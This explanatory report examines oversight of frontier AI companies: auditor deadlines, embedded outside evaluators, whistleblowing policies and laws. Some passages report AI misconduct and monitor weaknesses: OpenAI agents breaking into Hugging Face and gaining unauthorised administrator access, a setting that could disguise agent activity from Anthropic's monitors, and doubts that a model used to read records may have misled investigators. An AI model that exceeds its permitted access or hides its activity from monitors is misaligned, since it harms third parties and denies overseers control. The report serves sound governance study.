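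On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a January date for board reviews.

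All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline will not break any law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reports that the White House has been considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, the deadlines mostly give staff something to cite when they question management. An engineer can ask in January who the auditor is, and management would be embarrassed to have no answer.

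A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but finding people who understand its systems well enough to audit them will probably take longer.

### Outside evaluators who work inside the company

Most outside testers use a model through a remote connection, much as a customer would. They can find out what the model can do, but they can't see how the company monitors its own AI agents or who reads the warnings. Embedded assessment is meant to fix this by having independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

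*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangers from AI, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. The trial covered only a small part of what Anthropic does, but it is good evidence that a visitor can find problems that staff have missed.

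Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. The company should grant requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason whenever it refuses. Talking to staff matters as much as reading documents, because it lets evaluators compare the official account with what people do. Employees may also tell evaluators about worries they have never raised with their managers. But they may instead watch what they say, or move sensitive conversations to places where evaluators won't see them.

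A company that gives outside evaluators access will worry about its secrets. To protect them, evaluators can work on company laptops, sign confidentiality agreements, leave their notes in the building and wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. But a company that controls evaluators' notes and which rooms they may enter could also use security as an excuse to hide bad news from them.

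Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who find something serious would first tell a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person did too little, they would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's trust. In the gravest cases they would go to the government, though Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may be reluctant to agree to this while the arrangement is voluntary. METR's public account of the Anthropic trial describes no such formal procedure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings, so the question of what to do if it refused didn't come up.

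Evaluators need protection too. Charnock and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a promise by the company not to sue over honest testing within the agreed limits. They also want evaluators to be able to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer. An evaluation organisation might well want to silence an employee who upset an important company. These protections would need exceptions to the confidentiality agreement, and it is hard to say in advance which secrets an evaluator may take to an official.

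The proposal includes checks on whether a company's managers follow its published safety framework only as a possible extension, in an appendix. Its minimum programme covers the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what those agents can access, and the alignment of models. Evaluators who did only the minimum could find a broken monitor and still miss an executive who had skipped a required review.

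Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment with American nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The comparison is helpful, but nuclear inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner can't remove them.

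### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

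The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and once to fill gaps they had pointed out. They had about 1,300 unredacted records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and a large archive of the agents' messages. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

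For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The final collection was more than four times as large, and the researchers revised their report significantly as more data arrived. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the additional data. But the researchers were like auditors working from a sample that management chose, and they got more access because they complained and the company agreed to provide it.

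The researchers reached no conclusion about what OpenAI knew before the attack, or when. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, their conduct and reasoning, and whether the design of the test had contributed. None was about what managers or staff knew. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope, so the researchers did not test OpenAI's explanation of why its monitoring was off.

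OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, but the researchers had no mandate to check that claim. Several OpenAI staff told them that the models had shown related unauthorised behaviour since at least May. These accounts are suggestive, but the staff gave them after the attack, so they don't establish who had noticed the behaviour in May or whether anyone had warned management.

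METR had called for a broader inquiry that would also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR thought this could take weeks or months. The researchers could not read most of the records themselves in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

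### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and publishes?

Companies call many of these arrangements independent. A simple test is to ask who chooses the checkers, who pays them, who can dismiss them and who decides what the public hears.

| Who checks | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Owners; at Anthropic, the trust elects some directors | The company | Whoever appoints the directors | The board can order the company to publish |
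| Internal auditors, in a sound version of Schuett's proposal | The board | The company | The board | Normally nobody; reports go to the board |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Embedded evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues recommend | The company, on terms fixed in advance | No payment that depends on the findings | The company, unless the contract or the law prevents it | The evaluators, at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
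| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | Depends on the contract |

Payment was probably the smallest problem in the Hugging Face investigation. METR refuses fees for this sort of work, and it used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own data. OpenAI had more influence through its control over access, because METR needs AI companies to keep inviting it in. METR says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

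OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is a sensible defence, and a refusal to write it would have been very awkward for OpenAI, but it works only if researchers are willing to refuse. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive details but not findings that merely make it look bad, and would have the evaluators say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

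Under the accord, a company can choose its own auditor, so it can choose a lenient one. Financial regulation reduces this danger without removing it. In the United States, audit firms must disclose in writing any relationships that might affect their independence, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. Illinois has gone further than the accord in one respect. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they comply with the state's safety framework rules. The company can still pick the auditor, but it can't go without one. It would be better still if a regulator assigned the auditor, or at least if the board did so without the chief executive in the room.

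Even a well-protected outside evaluator depends on employees to explain the systems and suggest where to look. OpenAI had no power to dismiss anyone at METR, but NPR reported in October that it had dismissed the employee who was the technical contact for the investigation. The company said he had mishandled sensitive information, while he says he was told it was because of the way he communicated with METR. Whatever the reason, the next employee an evaluator asks for help will know about the dismissal.

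## What happens when an employee raises a concern inside the company?

Staff who don't want to go to outsiders can report a problem inside the company, but only two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published detailed rules for how this works. Both companies' rules would allow an engineer to report the missing virus test anonymously and forbid anyone to punish her for it. But OpenAI might never formally investigate her report, and Anthropic would normally give it to one of the two people who approved the release.

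### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026, which appears to be the latest version, applies to employees, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. The engineer could start with her manager, or go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. Compliance manages the line and can reply through it without learning who she is. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify her. Her report could still reveal who she is if it mentioned which version of the model her colleagues had tested and only three people knew that.

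How OpenAI handles an employee's report depends on how it classifies the report. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

The missing test could be either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI's first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. But the company counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies, and any breach of the law on AI safety, as misconduct. The classification may therefore depend on whether someone dropped the test deliberately or forgot it. The engineer probably doesn't know, and an investigation would be the natural way to find out.

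If OpenAI treats the engineer's concern as a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises the engineer an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

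If OpenAI treats her report as a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It consults experts on the subject and may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the right people have already dealt with. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The review has no deadline, but Compliance will tell the engineer when it is over.

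The difference between a misconduct investigation and a safety review matters most when leaders already know about the problem. Suppose the chief executive decided to launch knowing that staff had tested only the earlier version. A misconduct investigator would ask whether this broke company policy, and it probably did. In a safety review, Compliance would ask whether the right person had made the decision with enough information. The chief executive makes release decisions at OpenAI and knew the facts, so the review could end there.

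The classification also matters if the engineer refuses to work on the release. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise either kind of concern in good faith, but it protects refusal only when staff refuse to take part in misconduct. If she stops work before anyone has classified the problem, her refusal may not be protected.

OpenAI says it makes this split because people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, and because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. It therefore prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, and warns that some will be unhappy with the result. OpenAI's reasoning is a good argument against investigating every disagreement about risk. If one researcher thinks a filter should stop 99% of attacks and her colleagues think 95% is enough, nobody has done anything wrong. Interviewing them as suspects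 would make everyone more careful about what they say.

But whether anyone ran a test is a question of fact. OpenAI could investigate every report that staff skipped a required step, whether or not they meant to, and use the safety review only for disagreements about risk. The engineer then wouldn't have to guess at her colleagues' motives.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic published its first reporting policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The policy's main limit is that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, pointed this out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic handles other violations under internal rules that it has not published.

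An engineer at Anthropic could begin by asking informally about a possible violation, an option the company added in February. This would help if she wasn't sure whether the framework required a test of the exact version customers would get. If the answer didn't satisfy her, she could file a formal report, under her own name or anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool.

By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer then investigates. The officer knows the framework well and has the authority to fix a problem quickly. But they also decide, with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the assessment relied on a test of the wrong version, the officer would be investigating their own decision, having either missed the error or accepted it.

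Staff can report to someone other than the officer. Under the December version, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, and Anthropic says the February revision expanded the reporting channels. But the president is also an executive, and the engineer would have to guess whether the officer was at fault before choosing a recipient. Anthropic updates its board on noncompliance every quarter, so the directors should eventually hear about serious cases, though the update could easily come after the launch.

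The framework also limits what staff can report under this policy. Anthropic wrote its February reporting policy to match version 3.0 of the framework, and has been on version 3.4 since July. When the company drops a requirement, ignoring it is no longer a violation, so an employee who thought the change itself was dangerous would have no noncompliance to report. At OpenAI she could raise the same worry as a safety concern, though she wouldn't get an investigation.

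| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: framework violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith worry that the technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who handles it | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default |
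| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did the company break its framework? |
| Timing | Acknowledgement aimed at within 2 business days; update within 30 days | No deadline for the review | No public commitment to a deadline |
| When the board hears | Possibly, if the allegations are serious | If someone escalates the concern | Quarterly |

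### What the other developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety. It examines their public documents and sends them a questionnaire.

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on unpublished internal policies. In November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report violations of its safety framework. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. In 2026 it said nothing had changed. These deadlines are better than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has published, but outsiders can't check DeepMind's answers against its internal policies.

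Meta has an internal whistleblower policy and summarises it in its code of conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Meta is also developing a procedure for reports that the company has broken its AI safety framework or created a catastrophic risk. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If an engineer complained about an early launch that the Chief AI Officer had ordered, that officer would therefore receive the complaint.

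xAI has told the institute even less. In its 2025 answers, the only reportable concerns it listed were violations of laws and regulations, and it promised no timelines. An engineer there would have to argue that skipping the virus test was illegal. California's decision to make published frameworks binding has probably made that easier, but she might still need a lawyer to tell her whether her concern counted.

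The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the institute's questions on the subject. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to report violations of the law or company rules to a compliance officer, and forbids retaliation. The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy. Any of these companies may have better procedures than outsiders can see.

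### What the policy scores mean

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of them from international standards, including the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added some of its own for AI. The criteria fall into five groups:

- **Channels** covers who can report, what they can report, and to whom.
- **Protection** covers confidentiality and retaliation.
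- **Investigation** covers deadlines, appeals, and the independence and expertise of investigators.
- **Governance** covers record-keeping, training, outside certification and whether the company measures its results.
- **AI safety** covers reports on subjects such as broken safety frameworks and attempts to deceive evaluators.

The overall score gives each group equal weight. A company gets zero on any criterion for which the institute has no information.

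| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Governance | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
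| Mistral | Not scored | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top four and the rest is meaningful, although it partly reflects how willing companies are to answer questions. The order of the top three means very little, because Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.7 between the two editions, more than the gap between first place and third, even though the company reported no changes.

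Some of the individual scores also look wrong. In July, the institute gave OpenAI 0 on whether anonymous reporters and investigators can communicate. But OpenAI's policy promises that they can, and the Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI 10 in November. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6.

The companies' own answers aren't fully reliable either. When the institute asked whether staff were protected if they went to outsiders such as regulators and journalists, OpenAI chose the most generous answer available and added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. But the policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, and it mentions possible protection for going to the press only in its appendix on EU law.

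Even an accurate score would measure only what a company promises, not what it does. A company can have an excellent policy and still give dull assignments to employees who report concerns, understaff investigations or never tell staff that the reporting channel exists. The institute considers companies' records separately. It warned in July that Meta's reasonable policy scores were "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company.

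AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, sorts companies into three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including whom it protects, how investigations work and how long they take. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

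OpenAI had reached Level 1 before the campaign began. It published its first policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, and AIWI noted that it did so without a scandal or pressure from regulators. AIWI argues that insiders and the public can't tell whether to rely on a company's channels until they can read the policy, and adds that these policies contain no trade secrets.

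No frontier developer has reached Level 2 or regularly publishes the number and outcomes of the reports it receives. All nine companies in the July index scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest. It once informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR, and it has committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows its reporting policy. Publishing this kind of data is more common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

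A count of reports would not be enough, because two reports in a year at a company with 3,000 employees could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to report them. It would help to know how many employees gave their names when reporting, how many cases led to a correction, and how many of those who reported still worked there a year later. A small company might need to round these figures to avoid identifying anyone.

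### Should staff use these channels?

OpenAI wants staff to report internally so that it can understand problems early and learn from them, and so that it can protect its secrets. When it announced the January policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids except in legally protected disclosures, partly because of its technology's importance to national security. Internal reporting does help with both aims. A compliance officer can read an unredacted test result on the day the engineer reports it and ask the testers what happened, while a regulator might need weeks to learn which questions to ask. Studies of other industries also link internal reporting with fewer fines and lawsuits.

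Critics answer that the people who receive the reports depend on the executives whose decisions they may have to question. They made this complaint about OpenAI's older policy because its channels ran through the legal team, which also has to defend the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomed Compliance's larger role and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance was of Legal, HR and the executives. It also found no right of appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

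OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. xAI gave the same answer in 2025. This would answer much of the criticism if it were true in practice, but none of the four companies has published a case that shows it.

A promise in a policy may also be impossible to enforce. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't cancel those rights. An engineer who loses her job after a report would therefore usually need the protection of a statute. She might also struggle to get evidence,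 because OpenAI has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over its internal discussions of her report.

The OpenAI policy that protects people who raise concerns also lists mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Every company needs such rules, but safety staff routinely handle restricted data, and some talk to outside evaluators as part of their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on such grounds, including METR's technical contact at the company. The three told NPR that the stated grounds were a pretext, which OpenAI denies. AIWI's co-leader was much harsher about OpenAI after the dismissals than AIWI had been in January. Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour.

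The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, about 75% of recipients had first raised the problem internally, but 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had done so.

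The two groups aren't really comparable, because one consists of people with successful tips and the other of people whose employers punished them. If they were comparable, the figures would mean that people who reported internally first faced retaliation about six times as often as the rest. Much of that difference can also be explained by the fact that a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures are therefore a better argument for anonymity than against internal reporting itself.

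Anonymity only helps if staff know about the channel and trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One person who answered its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried, so the problem could be less common than it sounds. A company could easily fix the training problem by making the course compulsory for everyone.

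The engineer's best choice depends on what she thinks happened. If she believes her colleagues forgot the test in the rush to launch, telling her manager or the Integrity Line will probably get it run sooner than going to a regulator. If she suspects senior leaders dropped it deliberately, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally is sensible, because an internal report may warn the people responsible. OpenAI's policy also allows her to go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

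## Which disclosures does the law protect?

An employee who reports a concern to a manager or regulator may need legal protection from punishment by her employer. A report that has this protection is called a protected disclosure. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of law-breaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff break no law. An employer can therefore lawfully fire someone for reporting such a danger to a suitable official, even if she is right about it.

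The missing virus test probably counts as law-breaking, because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. In a second case, the company runs every test it promised and finds that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus. The results fall just short of the danger threshold in the company's framework, so management goes ahead with the launch. The researcher who ran the tests thinks the threshold is far too high. She may well be right, but no law sets the threshold, and the company has followed its own rules.

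American federal law would do little for her. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal act that protects warnings of danger covers only government employees, and private-sector protections generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. Her protection therefore depends mostly on state law, above all California's.

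### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. One chapter places duties on AI companies, and another, beginning at section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, protects their staff. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

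In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic has a framework for complying with SB 53, so that count is probably out of date.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of these things:

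- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

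The researcher's worry about the virus fits this definition fairly well. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model to kill 1,000 people. The threshold of 50 applies to the size of the incident, so 1,000 deaths would far exceed it, even though the expected number of deaths is ten. It is less clear whether a 1% chance is "material", because the statute gives no minimum probability.

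Many serious dangers don't meet the definition. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. The model did carry out a cyberattack, but an employee who expected only a break-in on that scale would have struggled to show $1 billion of damage. She would have had to argue that the same abilities could soon cause much more damage. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the definition.

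The definition works least well for harm caused by a company's own leaders. If a chief executive told a model to attack a rival's network, the attack would fall outside the second item on the list, however much damage it did, because a human directed it. Staff could still report the attack as a crime under California's older law, but they might have no protection if they reported a plan before anyone had broken the law.

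### Who can report in California, and to whom

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only if they come from a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

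The researcher who tests for dangerous knowledge of viruses is almost certainly covered, but the engineer who prepares the release may not be. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only part of the safety team. A court may eventually decide, but the engineer would have to report before she knew the answer. She may get a clue from her employer, which must tell covered employees about their rights. If it sends each of them a written notice every year, she can see whether she gets one, but it can put up a poster instead, which wouldn't show her whether she is covered.

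A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for companies. The law protects her, even if she turns out to be wrong, when she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

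Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in this list means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The act almost certainly means California's Attorney General, since another part of it requires the Attorney General to report every year to the state's legislature and governor. It is still unclear whether a member of Congress qualifies. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR.

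Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. For safety concerns, OpenAI's own policy doesn't guarantee the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing with officers and directors.

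An employee can use the internal channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company works out who she is, she could lose her job over an honest but poorly supported report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

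Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is much older and covers every employee in every industry. It protects reports of suspected breaches of state or federal law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. A law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, adds that an employer may not punish someone because it believes she has reported a breach or might report one. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

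SB 53 made this older section more useful by creating new legal duties for companies. Any employee can now report that a large developer has ignored its own framework, misled the public about its compliance or failed to report a critical safety incident. An engineer can report the missing virus test even if she isn't a covered employee, as long as the test is in the framework that binds the company. If the company has run every test but the threshold is too high, she probably needs to be a covered employee for her report to be protected.

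### What an employee can win in court

SB 53's rules on proof favour employees. A covered employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. She may also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, according to FindLaw's text of the section as in force on 1 January 2026. The judge must consider whether retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A quick order could help her more than damages awarded several years later.

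The financial penalties are weaker. A court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins her case, but Luskin points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay, compensation or punitive damages. She may still get these, because an employee can combine SB 53's remedies with those in other California laws. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

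### The European Union

EU law also protects reports of law-breaking rather than danger as such, but the EU's AI Act makes more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including serious foreseeable harm to public health and safety. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A researcher who thinks her company's danger threshold is far too high can argue that the company is breaching the act by failing to mitigate a systemic risk.

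Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true, including information about breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely. It applies to employees, freelancers, contractors' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, since in the Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

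Staff in the EU can report inside the company or directly to an authority. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Staff can also report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Office opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. The Directive's deadlines apply to national authorities, so a person who reports to the AI Office has a weaker legal claim to an answer by a particular date.

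Unlike SB 53, the Directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they have already reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy the evidence, or if reporting to it would risk retaliation. A researcher who learned on a Friday that her company would publish the weights of a dangerous model on Monday would have a good argument for going public, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

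The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. So if a company keeps a dangerous model for its own researchers, there may be no breach of the act to report.

The Directive also works only through national law. Several countries were late to pass theirs, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany. The European Commission had found in 2024 that some national laws covered too few subjects or protected whistleblowers too weakly. A country whose law lists the EU rules whose breaches people may report must include the AI Act in that list. Ireland avoids this problem because its Protected Disclosures Act covers breaches of legal obligations in general. It also covers danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

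### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York staff are still fairly well protected, because the state's general employment law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this law also protects contractors and doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

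Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires an anonymous reporting process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as improvements on California's law. Illinois staff will also be able to use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

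The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give much more protection to people who report dangers that break no law. The bill is S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration, a practice that Luskin says SB 53 allows.

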